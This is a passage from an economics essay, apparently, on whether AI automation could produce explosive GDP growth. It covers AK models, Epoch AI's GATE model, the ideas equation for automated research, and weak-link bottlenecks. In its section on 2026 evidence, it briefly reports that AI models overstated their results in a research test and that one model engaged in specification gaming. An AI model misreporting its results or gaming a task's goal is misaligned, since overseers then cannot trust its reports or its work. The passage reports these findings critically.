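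This is correct about the very long run, but it matters much less over a decade or two. Suppose that a 10 per cent increase in machines raises output by 9 per cent, and that the capital ratio starts at 1. GDP grows by 18 per cent a year at first. Growth slows to 13 per cent after about 13 years, when the capital stock has grown tenfold, and to just below 10 per cent after about 32 years, when the stock is a hundred times its original size. A scarce input slows growth more if firms cannot use less of it, and the calculation leaves out the time needed to build mines and power stations.

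Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect hardware to limit growth. Copying a trained AI model is nearly instant, but every copy needs a computer to run on, and physical work needs robots. In their framework, long-run output grows only as fast as the stock of this hardware, whose owners receive nearly all income. Forecasts of explosive growth from automation therefore depend largely on how fast the world is expected to build computers and robots.

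### Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent

Korinek and Suh apply this theory to an advanced economy that automates all work within 20 years. They treat work as a set of tasks that differ in complexity, and machines take over the simplest first. Automation pushes wages down by crowding people into the remaining tasks, while investment pushes wages up by giving each worker more equipment. If people's abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse while output grows rapidly. If there is no such limit and automation is slow enough, wages can keep rising.

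Their growth rate of about 18 per cent implies a ratio of capital to annual output of about 1.1 if saving is 25 per cent and depreciation 5 per cent. With higher saving, the ratio could be higher. The growth rate therefore depends partly on how productive the machines are. In an AK model, the date of full automation affects when fast growth begins but not how fast it is. A critic could therefore accept or reject the 18 per cent rate whether they expect full automation within 20 years or in 60.

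Korinek and Phil Trammell's survey of growth theory, forthcoming in the *Annual Review of Economics*, distinguishes two ways AI can speed up growth. Machines can reproduce themselves, and they can improve themselves when AI does research. The AK formula covers only reproduction, so any growth from AI research would be in addition to what the formula predicts.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also found several ways AI could accelerate growth. People could expand an AI workforce much faster than the human population grows. A larger workforce also produces more ideas, so doubling the machines could more than double output. Automating many tasks within a short time also gives a burst of growth, even if nothing else changes. In their models, growth becomes explosive if AI can do most or all tasks, even without the contribution from ideas and even when investment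 takes time. They therefore considered explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it unwarranted, partly because regulation or physical bottlenecks might hinder it.

### GATE and growth before full automation

Epoch AI's GATE model covers the years before machines can do everything. In the model, investment buys AI chips and pays for research that improves chips and algorithms. The resulting computing power makes AI capable of more tasks and runs the AI workers that do them. Output rises, and part of it is reinvested.

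In Potlogea and Ho's (2025) model, presented in *AI and explosive growth redux*, world growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and it passes 30 per cent a year when AI has automated roughly 50 to 70 per cent. This surprised them because the model includes bottlenecks. Its elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so plentiful AI labour in some tasks is a poor replacement for scarce human labour in others.

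A simplified calculation shows how 30 per cent can be enough. With that elasticity and equally important tasks, if AI does 30 per cent of the work in unlimited amounts and people move to the remaining 70 per cent, the effective workforce grows by a factor of about 2.5. If this happened over five years and the capital stock kept pace, GDP would grow by about 20 per cent a year. If automation then stopped at 30 per cent, AI could not expand the effective workforce any further, and growth would fall back towards its old rate. Much of GATE's early acceleration is therefore a large level effect spread over a few years, rather than the lasting growth of an AK model.

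The results of the same calculation depend on whether people can change jobs. If nobody could move out of the automated tasks, the ceiling would be 1.7, and growth would average about 12 per cent over the five years.

GATE has optional settings that stop workers from moving between tasks, limit developers to capturing only part of the value of their research, and make investors unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do. With all three switched on, growth is 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, close to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

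The model is weakest on investment. It implies that the world should have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of everything it produced. That is fifty times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. In the model, full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn each year, so even a vast investment would pay off if it brought automation forward. Allowing for investors' uncertainty and for value they cannot capture lowers the share only to about 15 per cent.

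Potlogea and Ho see this discrepancy partly as evidence that the world is investing too little. They also accept that investors may know something the model omits, and they cannot identify the main cause. The second explanation deserves more weight in near-term forecasts. GATE's growth in the first few years depends on spending that did not happen, so its early growth figures cannot be right, whatever AI turns out to be able to do.

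Potlogea and Ho themselves call GATE's default result of 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely", and Erdil doubts its headline figure of 30 per cent. Potlogea and Ho argue that the model is still worth taking seriously because fast growth kept appearing when they changed the settings, and because some of its omissions lower its growth estimates. GATE has no growth in TFP, for example, and leaves out AI that rapidly improves its own software without more chips. But it also leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI, the robots that manual work would need, and the market power of AI companies, all of which could slow growth.

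Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, wanted a clearer economic justification for parts of the model, especially the trade-off between using computing power to train AI models and to run them. He also noted that AI research can harm people other than those who fund it, for example by causing political instability. Including such harms in GATE would lower the level of investment that is best for society, though it might not change how much companies choose to spend.

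Potlogea and Ho suggest that forecasters are probably miscalibrated if they give less than a 1 per cent chance, or more than a 99 per cent chance, to growth above 30 per cent a year by the end of the century. A forecaster can accept this wide range and still consider such growth very unlikely before 2040.

### Moll and Imas's five conditions

Moll and Imas accept the theory. They write that nothing in standard growth models keeps growth in single digits, and that an undergraduate textbook model can produce an explosion with innocent-looking inputs. They also believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. Their doubts are about the next 10 to 15 years, and they list five conditions that must all hold for growth to reach double digits:

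1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent growth is not a forecast. Moll has also bet $40,000 that US GDP per person will not grow by 15 per cent in any year up to 2033, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). In the AK formula, growth of 4 to 5 per cent corresponds to a capital ratio of about 2.5 to 2.8. An economy could automate everything and still grow at their baseline rate if a machine worker cost a little over a year's wages.

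The chance that all the necessary conditions hold depends on how many there are. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the probability that all five would hold is 17 per cent. If only three were necessary, it would be 34 per cent. The conditions are not independent, however. Fast automation and fast research would probably arrive together, which raises the chance that all the conditions hold.

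Double-digit growth within 15 years requires fast automation, but not of the whole economy. Growth passes 15 per cent in Anthropic's extreme scenario with AI in office work alone, and 20 per cent in GATE with less than a third of tasks automated. Both bursts of growth would fade if automation stalled. Even lasting growth may not require the final tasks to be automated quickly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that learn from data, so that the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly. Growth in the model still becomes explosive once the economy can accumulate capital.

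Rapid GDP growth is hard to achieve unless a large share of spending continues to go to what machines produce. GDP growth is roughly the average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by its share of spending. If automated industries grow by 30 per cent a year and everything else by 2 per cent, overall growth reaches 10 per cent only if automated industries account for at least 29 per cent of spending. If they grow by 20 per cent, they need 44 per cent. That share may fall as machine-made goods get cheaper. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones give conditions under which growth stays steady even with near-complete automation, because spending moves to the tasks that machines have not taken over.

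Moll and Imas think that several kinds of work could keep their share. Some work produces relational goods, which people value partly because a person provides them. Other work is in "messy" jobs, which combine tasks so closely that automating one does not remove the worker. The investment firm William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach* gives the example of radiology. Computers can read scans very well, as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016, but pay for radiologists and the number in training are at record highs because the job involves much more than reading scans. This is good evidence that a job can survive the automation of one of its tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that can do all of them, which is the case the AK model describes.

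The condition about buyers combines two claims, that workers lose their income and that owners want only a limited amount. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an earlier post in Imas's newsletter, illustrates the worry about demand with an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, workers earn nothing. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts, or 200 items across all owners, so most of the machines' capacity to produce 10,000 goes unused.

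The example only works if the owners want nothing else. If they wanted better houses, medical research or more machines, they would buy those, and investment counts towards GDP just as consumption does. Governments could also give workers money to spend. EconoTimes reports Fernández-Villaverde's estimate that keeping the consumption of hand-to-mouth households on trend would temporarily cost no more than a fifth of GDP. A country whose output was growing by 10 per cent a year could afford that, though it might not choose to. Fast growth therefore requires investment but does not strictly require mass consumption. Without saving, the formula gives no growth, and firms are unlikely to keep investing if they doubt that anyone will ever buy what they make.

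Cyber incidents would have to be enormous to slow growth much on their own. In the formula, destroyed capital acts like extra depreciation, so attacks would have to destroy a tenth of the capital stock every year to reduce growth from 20 to 10 per cent. Smaller attacks could also slow growth by making firms afraid to connect AI to their systems, but that is a reason for slow automation, which Moll and Imas already list. Double-digit growth could continue despite many serious incidents, as long as the damage was limited.

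Explosive progress in research is not strictly necessary either. GATE reaches 20 per cent growth without any rise in TFP, and a fully automated economy with a capital ratio of 1 would grow by 20 per cent a year with no further inventions. But the ratio first has to fall from 3.5 to 1, and machines have to become able to do all human work. At 10 per cent a year, the fall in the ratio would take 12 years. Starting today, that would take up most of Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years, so for automation alone to sustain 20 per cent growth within that period, machines would have to get cheaper faster than this. AI that automates research is the most obvious way for that to happen.

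## When AI speeds up research

Better AI could do more research, and some of that research would produce still better AI. Economists on both sides of the debate describe this feedback with the same equation, which they first used to explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. Depending on the inputs, the equation implies either that AI will raise output by well under 1 per cent by 2030 or that output will rise without limit within a few years.

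### The ideas equation

The equation treats knowledge as a stock of *ideas*, meaning all the methods and designs that make work more productive:

growth rate of ideas = constant × (research input)^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research can run in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them speeds it up by only 41 per cent, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

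The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth steady for ever. If it is above 0, each discovery makes the next proportional gain harder, and growth fades unless research input keeps rising. The economist Charles Jones proposed this theory, called *semi-endogenous growth*, in 1995. When λ is 1, research input must double β times for every doubling of ideas to keep growth steady.

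In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists found that research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years in the United States. They estimate that β is 3.1 for the whole economy, so each doubling of TFP requires about 8.6 times as much research.

Their best-known example is the computer chip. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of research effort, while chip density doubled about twenty times, so β for chips is only about 0.2. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but chip research produced far more progress for each doubling of effort.

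### Why the effect can be small

Korinek and colleagues include the equation in the Anthropic Institute's model, with λ at 1 and β at 2.86, which is Bloom's estimate converted to the model's units. Without AI, research spending grows by 4.8 per cent a year, because GDP grows by 2 per cent and research takes a rising share of it. Ideas therefore grow by about 1.7 per cent a year (4.8 divided by 2.86). If research spending stopped growing, their growth rate would halve in about 21 years.

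In this model, AI affects research mainly by making the economy richer. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32 per cent higher in 2030, so a research budget that takes the same share of GDP is also 32 per cent higher, or 28 log points. Dividing that by 2.86 gives about 10 per cent more ideas in the long run. But by 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger.

The gain takes so long because the extra research raises a small growth rate by about a third, from 1.7 to 2.2 per cent a year for ideas. The rate reaches 2.2 per cent only at the end of the period. If the larger budget then stayed in place, half the long-run gain would take about 15 years to arrive.

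A much larger increase would raise growth more, but that effect would also fade. Suppose research input rose tenfold overnight and otherwise followed its old path. With the same exponents, growth in ideas would jump from 1.7 to 17 per cent a year. It would halve within two and a half years and fall to about 4 per cent after eight and a half, and the stock of ideas would end up 2.2 times as large as without the increase. A one-off rise in research input, however large, has a level effect rather than a lasting growth effect, which would require the input to keep rising.

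### When research feeds back on itself

For most of history, the input rose because of a loop between ideas and people. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues that semi-endogenous theory explains both this period and recent steady growth fairly well. The loop weakened once people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. AI could restore the loop. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises the version in Davidson's 2021 report, where more ideas lead to more AI systems, which lead to more ideas.

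Aghion, Jones and Jones considered the case where machines do all the research and the amount they do rises in proportion to the stock of ideas. The stock of ideas then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the equation, so the growth rate depends on that stock raised to the power λ − β. Growth still fades if β is larger than λ, stays constant if the two are equal, and accelerates if β is smaller.

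The table applies this to AI software, assuming that λ is 1, that AI does all the software research, and that the first doubling in quality takes a year.

| Doubling of software quality | Months taken if β = 0.5 | Months taken if β = 1 | Months taken if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |
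| All five | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |

With β at 0.5, the doublings come so quickly that an infinite number of them fit into 41 months. Economists call this a *singularity*. Nothing real can become infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out must have taken over by then.

### Which side of the threshold AI is on

The usual way to find out, according to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is to compare past growth in algorithm quality with past growth in research inputs. If quality has grown faster, β is smaller than λ, and fully automated research would accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures research effort by the number of human researchers and concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. If so, the first systems able to fully automate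 AI development could produce far better ones within months, even without more computing power.

The same history can imply either explosive or fading progress, depending on what counts as a research input. If software quality doubles every year while the number of researchers grows by half, effort doubles 0.58 times for each doubling of quality, which implies explosive progress. But AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. If their computing power grows fourfold a year and counts for half of the input, total input doubles about 1.3 times for each doubling of quality, and progress fades. Explosive progress would be even harder to achieve with automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips, because better software would multiply the researchers but not their computers.

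Past growth rates also show only the ratio of the two exponents. A λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.125 fits the same history as a λ of 1 with a β of 0.5. Both lead to a singularity, but it takes about 12 years in the first case and three and a half in the second. Limits on parallel research can therefore delay a singularity without preventing it, for example if a million AI researchers who start work on the same day mostly repeat each other's experiments.

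Historical data may be a poor guide because they come from a period when research input grew fairly steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research when input does not grow steadily as something economists have yet to measure.

### Adding the rest of the economy

Software is only one area of research, and progress in one area can help another. Better chips let researchers test more software, and better software helps engineers design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a semi-endogenous model of this technological feedback loop between research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They also included an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. So an area of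 research that could not sustain its own acceleration may still contribute to explosive growth.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, states the condition in terms of money. Growth explodes when each dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

A rough calculation with Korinek and colleagues' exponents shows how automation can carry the economic loop across the threshold. A 1 per cent rise in research spending eventually gives 0.35 per cent more ideas, which raise TFP by 0.21 per cent. Once firms have invested in response, output rises by 0.21 divided by labour's share of income:

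- If labour's share is 60 per cent, output rises by 0.35 per cent. That pays for more research, which adds another 0.12 per cent, and so on. The rounds shrink, and an initial 1 per cent gain in output ends at about 1.5 per cent.
- If labour's share is 20 per cent, output rises by 1.05 per cent, which is more than the rise in spending that produced it. Each round is larger than the last, and growth accelerates.

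The threshold is a labour share of 21 per cent. The calculation assumes that new ideas improve machines as much as they help people, and that each factor's share of income stays fixed. In Korinek and colleagues' model, ideas make only labour more productive, which keeps the economic loop at 0.35 however much work machines take over. They say that letting ideas improve capital too would have only small effects by 2030 but larger ones later. The two papers, which share Korinek as an author, therefore conflict less than their results suggest. One calculates a few years of growth without the feedback from ideas to AI, and the other studies the effects of that feedback.

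The economic loop is slow because research takes decades to have its full effect at these exponents. Software can improve much faster. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Although 5 per cent is a small share, the simulation also assumes complete automation of software research, which no company has achieved. The result holds even when some tasks stay slow, if automation advances fast enough, so forecasters also have to assume a speed for automation.

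In *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress at roughly 50 per cent for software alone, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. This order makes sense because Bloom's figures imply a low β for chips, and producing more chips of an existing design hardly requires new ideas. But the loops that are more likely to keep going are also slower, because a chip factory takes years to build and a software update takes days.

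### From the equation to dates

To turn the equation into a timetable, forecasters need to link research progress to the work AI can do. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Either ten times as many chips or algorithms that are ten times as efficient would increase effective compute tenfold.

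The forecaster chooses how much effective compute AI would need to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and how much it would need to do all of them. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in chip and software research, and this added research input makes effective compute grow faster. Higher output and investor interest also increase spending on chips. Davidson estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that AI would go from doing 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to doing all of them in less than three years.

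Suppose that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the step from one to the other takes four years. If automated research doubles the pace halfway through, so that each further tenfold increase takes six months, the step takes three years. The size of the compute gap is a guess, and it matters as much as the speed-up from automated research. If the gap were 100 million, the step would take eight years without the speed-up.

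*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, gives month-by-month dates. Its takeoff forecast uses a *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster AI software improves than it would if only people did the research. The multiplier is about 5 when AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. It rises to 25 later that year, when AI outperforms the best human researchers, then to 250, and to about 2,000 with superintelligence at the end of the year. At 250, one month brings as much progress as people would make in 21 years. In the ideas equation, the multiplier already includes λ, because it measures the speed of research and not the number of researchers. For the multiplier to keep rising, β must stay low through far more doublings than the historical data cover.

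The authors' median dates were somewhat later than the scenario's even when they published it. At the end of 2025 they released a revised model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had. The main reason was that, although they kept the research loop in the model, they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding completely.

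If growth jumps from 2 to 30 per cent a year, delaying the jump by three years cuts GDP at the end of the forecast by just over half, as long as the boom has started by then. Two forecasters who agree completely about automated research can therefore publish very different GDP figures for 2035 if they expect the boom to start at different times.

### Faster AI progress and faster GDP growth

Better software raises output only if people use it, so a progress multiplier of 250 need not make GDP grow 250 times faster, or even noticeably faster at first. Suppose research doubled the logarithmic gain per task in the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, but people used AI for only 10 per cent of the affected work instead of 40. The TFP gain would be 1.6 per cent, half what it is in the original scenario.

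AI companies may also choose research over wider use. Chips that run experiments cannot serve customers at the same time, so a company that expects a software explosion has a reason to use its chips for research instead of products that would raise GDP sooner. Governments may have similar priorities. In *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argues that competition between countries would push them to automate AI research, chip design, cyber operations and military technology first. This could increase a country's power far more than its GDP, even if broad automation would do more for growth.

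In a 2025 podcast, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI extended existing trends and thought AI might write all code by the end of the decade. Yet they projected GDP growth of only about 10 per cent a year by 2035. They expected economists to find that figure absurdly high and people in AI to find it absurdly low. They said their forecasting method broke down after 2040.

Broad automation can also raise GDP before the research loop has started. Forecasters who reject the software explosion therefore still have to explain why automation would not raise growth. Anyone who predicts faster growth from a software explosion also has to explain how better software leads to more output.

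### The evidence of 2026

The most direct evidence on automated research comes from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

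Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that, on Epoch AI's scale, "led" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. To produce these estimates, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and messages. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the results. A company's own model is an imperfect judge of its own contribution, but a general bias towards high grades would not easily explain so large a rise in six months.

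The figure measures the share of research that AI leads, but the equation uses total research input. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work in no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of 1.35. The actual effect could be larger because AI also helps with other work, or smaller because people have to check what it does. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. If λ is 1, effective research input had therefore less than doubled.

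Even doubling research at every AI company would only slightly increase research across the economy. If AI research made up a tenth of all US research, doubling it would raise total input by 10 per cent. With a β of 2.86, that gives about 3 per cent more ideas in the long run. The calculation leaves out the help that better AI gives to every other field, which Davidson and colleagues' technological loop includes.

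Forecasters also cannot tell from a single measurement of speed which side of the threshold AI research is on. They need to know how much more effective each improvement in AI makes research, and how much harder the next improvement is. A series of speed estimates, published alongside the growth in staff, computing power and model quality, would be much more useful than the percentage of tasks that AI leads.

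AI models do less well on tests of originality. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the method, could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

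This matters for the assumption of *full* automation, which the most explosive results require. If AI can run experiments but people must still supply the new ideas, those people limit how far research input can rise. However, the test covers only one invention, and human researchers do not produce a comparable advance every time they try. A fairer comparison would give several research teams the same starting point and budget.

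Epoch AI found a similar result in a wider test of six models on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

Models also seem to be improving at the creative parts of research. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the length of training, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas. (Specification gaming, or meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, is a serious fault in a researcher.) The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test that used difficult moments from real research sessions.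 Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

OpenAI has gone further in automating routine model development. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training after the company gave it a loosely specified instruction. This supports a higher estimate of the automated share of research engineering. Because Sol used established methods, the result gives little information about how quickly new methods get harder to find.

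Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can produce ideas that people could not. Edelman said in 2025 that she would not be very surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, within five years. An AI-assisted proof came in November 2026. This means AI can greatly increase research input in a field that needs little besides thought, and problems that were very hard for people may be much easier for machines. An estimate of β from human research could therefore be too high for AI's first years in a field, while it works through problems that people could not solve.

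In most research that raises GDP, testing an idea takes longer than it does in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof in minutes, but a new battery has to go through thousands of charging cycles, and a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover. More AI researchers could design better experiments and run fewer of them, but they could not make each one as quick as checking a proof. The mathematical results are strong evidence for a higher research input in algorithms and theory, including parts of AI research. They are much weaker evidence for raising λ in medicine or materials, where additional researchers may still have to wait for the same experiments.

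## Tasks that stay slow and hold back the rest

The main economic argument against explosive growth is that an economy needs many kinds of work, and AI may not be able to do all of them. The work that still needs people would then take up a growing share of total spending and limit how much the economy can produce, however cheap everything else becomes. Economists call such tasks *bottlenecks* or *weak links*.

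The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. It was partly inspired by the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The shuttle exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. Charles Jones gives an example from computing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what the computer should work on.

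### How easily one task can replace another

Suppose a clinic spends half its budget on diagnosis and half on nursing, and AI then halves the price of diagnosis. The clinic might keep buying the two in the same proportions, and then diagnosis falls to a third of its costs. Or it might buy twice as much diagnosis for each day of nursing, perhaps by testing for rarer illnesses, so that diagnosis still takes half the budget.

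The elasticity of substitution is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It is roughly the percentage by which the clinic increases diagnosis relative to nursing when the relative price of diagnosis falls by 1 per cent. At any value below 1, the clinic buys more diagnosis, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so nursing takes up almost the whole budget as diagnosis becomes almost free. Above 1, the clinic would use diagnosis in place of nursing, and there would be no bottleneck.

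When the elasticity is 0.5, the effect on output follows the same arithmetic as average speed. A driver who covers half a route ten times as fast raises the average speed for the trip by 82 per cent. Going a hundred times as fast on that half raises it by 98 per cent, and even covering that half instantly would only double it.

A clinic has one more option, which is to retrain the diagnosticians as nurses. If they are as good as the existing nurses, the clinic can do twice as much nursing, and its output is four times what it was. In general, if AI makes a share s of all tasks free (measured by cost) and the elasticity e is below 1, output is multiplied by

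- (1 − s)^(−e/(1−e)) if workers stay in their old tasks
- (1 − s)^(−1/(1−e)) if workers and other resources move to the remaining tasks

| Elasticity | Half of tasks free, workers stay | Half free, workers move | 90% free, workers stay | 90% free, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
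| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | 2,154 times |

Each of these gains is a one-time rise in the level of output. But if output quadruples over ten years, growth averages 15 per cent a year above the baseline. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, making 90 per cent of tasks free over twenty years could add about 18 points a year. Partial automation therefore can't raise growth for ever when there are weak links, but it can raise it enormously for a decade or two. The large figures are upper limits because they assume unlimited machines and workers who can switch freely between occupations, such as from accountant to electrician.

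Some well-known estimates are much smaller. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that unlimited free software would raise US GDP by 2 per cent or less, because software makes up only 2 per cent of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.3, making all cognitive labour infinitely productive would raise GDP by 18 per cent, if this labour earns a third of GDP, as they assume. Conversable Economist quotes a gain of 19 per cent from Jones's newer article, where AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2, so the larger share of tasks and the lower elasticity almost cancel out.

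Both figures assume that workers don't change jobs, so the office workers whose tasks become free produce nothing else, even though the rest of the economy is short of labour. If they and their equipment could move, the 18 per cent would become 78 per cent. The true figure would probably lie between the two and rise over time, as people retrained and young people chose different careers.

### Baumol's account of where the money goes

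The shift of spending towards slowly improving work is called Baumol's growth disease, and the OECD economists subtract its effect from their estimates. It works largely through wages. The standard example is a string quartet, which needs four musicians for as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's time. Factory workers produce and earn far more than they did then, so orchestras have to raise pay too in order to attract musicians. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applies this to AI and argues that growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

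A simple calculation shows how quickly these tasks can slow an economy down. Suppose AI-made goods and human services each start with half of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Productivity rises by 20 per cent a year in AI-made goods and 1 per cent in human services, and workers can move freely between the two.

| Year | Share of spending on AI-made goods | Growth of the whole economy |
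|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 7% | 2.3% |

AI improves just as fast in year 30 as at the start, but by then people spend so little on what it makes that the improvement hardly affects GDP. The calculation assumes that the division of work between AI and people stays fixed. If AI took over some of the human services each year, the share of spending on its output could stay at 50 per cent, and growth could stay above 10 per cent. So a forecaster needs to know how fast AI takes over new tasks, as well as how fast it improves at the ones it already does.

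### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti try to measure that process in US history and project it forward. Their model has a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential.

To measure past automation, the researchers had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more tasks for each part of the economy and estimate what share of each task machines did at different dates. Across private business, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still did.

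Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output and income. In the standard accounts, capital has become 1 per cent less effective each year since 1950, although machines have obviously improved. Weak links can explain this discrepancy. Firms spread their capital over more and more tasks while people concentrate on fewer, so capital looks less effective and labour looks more effective. For private business as a whole, they estimate that machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

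They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 per cent, and the economy would have lost at least 87 per cent of its TFP growth. Better machines alone would have done little for growth because spending would have moved to the work that people still did, which is Baumol's effect at the level of tasks.

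Their forecast has two main scenarios:

| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

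Jones and Tonetti's projections have changed between versions. In January 2026, they projected output 4 per cent above trend by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060, and warned that the results were very preliminary. The table uses the March version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post, quotes a later version with an elasticity of 0.2, in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the faster scenario. Jones showed the same figure in slides for a talk in May.

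The faster scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, well above what the United States has achieved since, so its dates are already too early. It is more useful for estimating how long a growth explosion would take to build up, which is about 40 years from whenever machines in general start improving the way computers do.

In the historical scenario, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or always leave 3 per cent to people. Growth explodes in the first case and fades in the second, but only in the distant future. Someone sure that AI will one day do everything could therefore still expect slow growth for the rest of this century, provided that automation continues at its old pace.

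### How much depends on the assumptions

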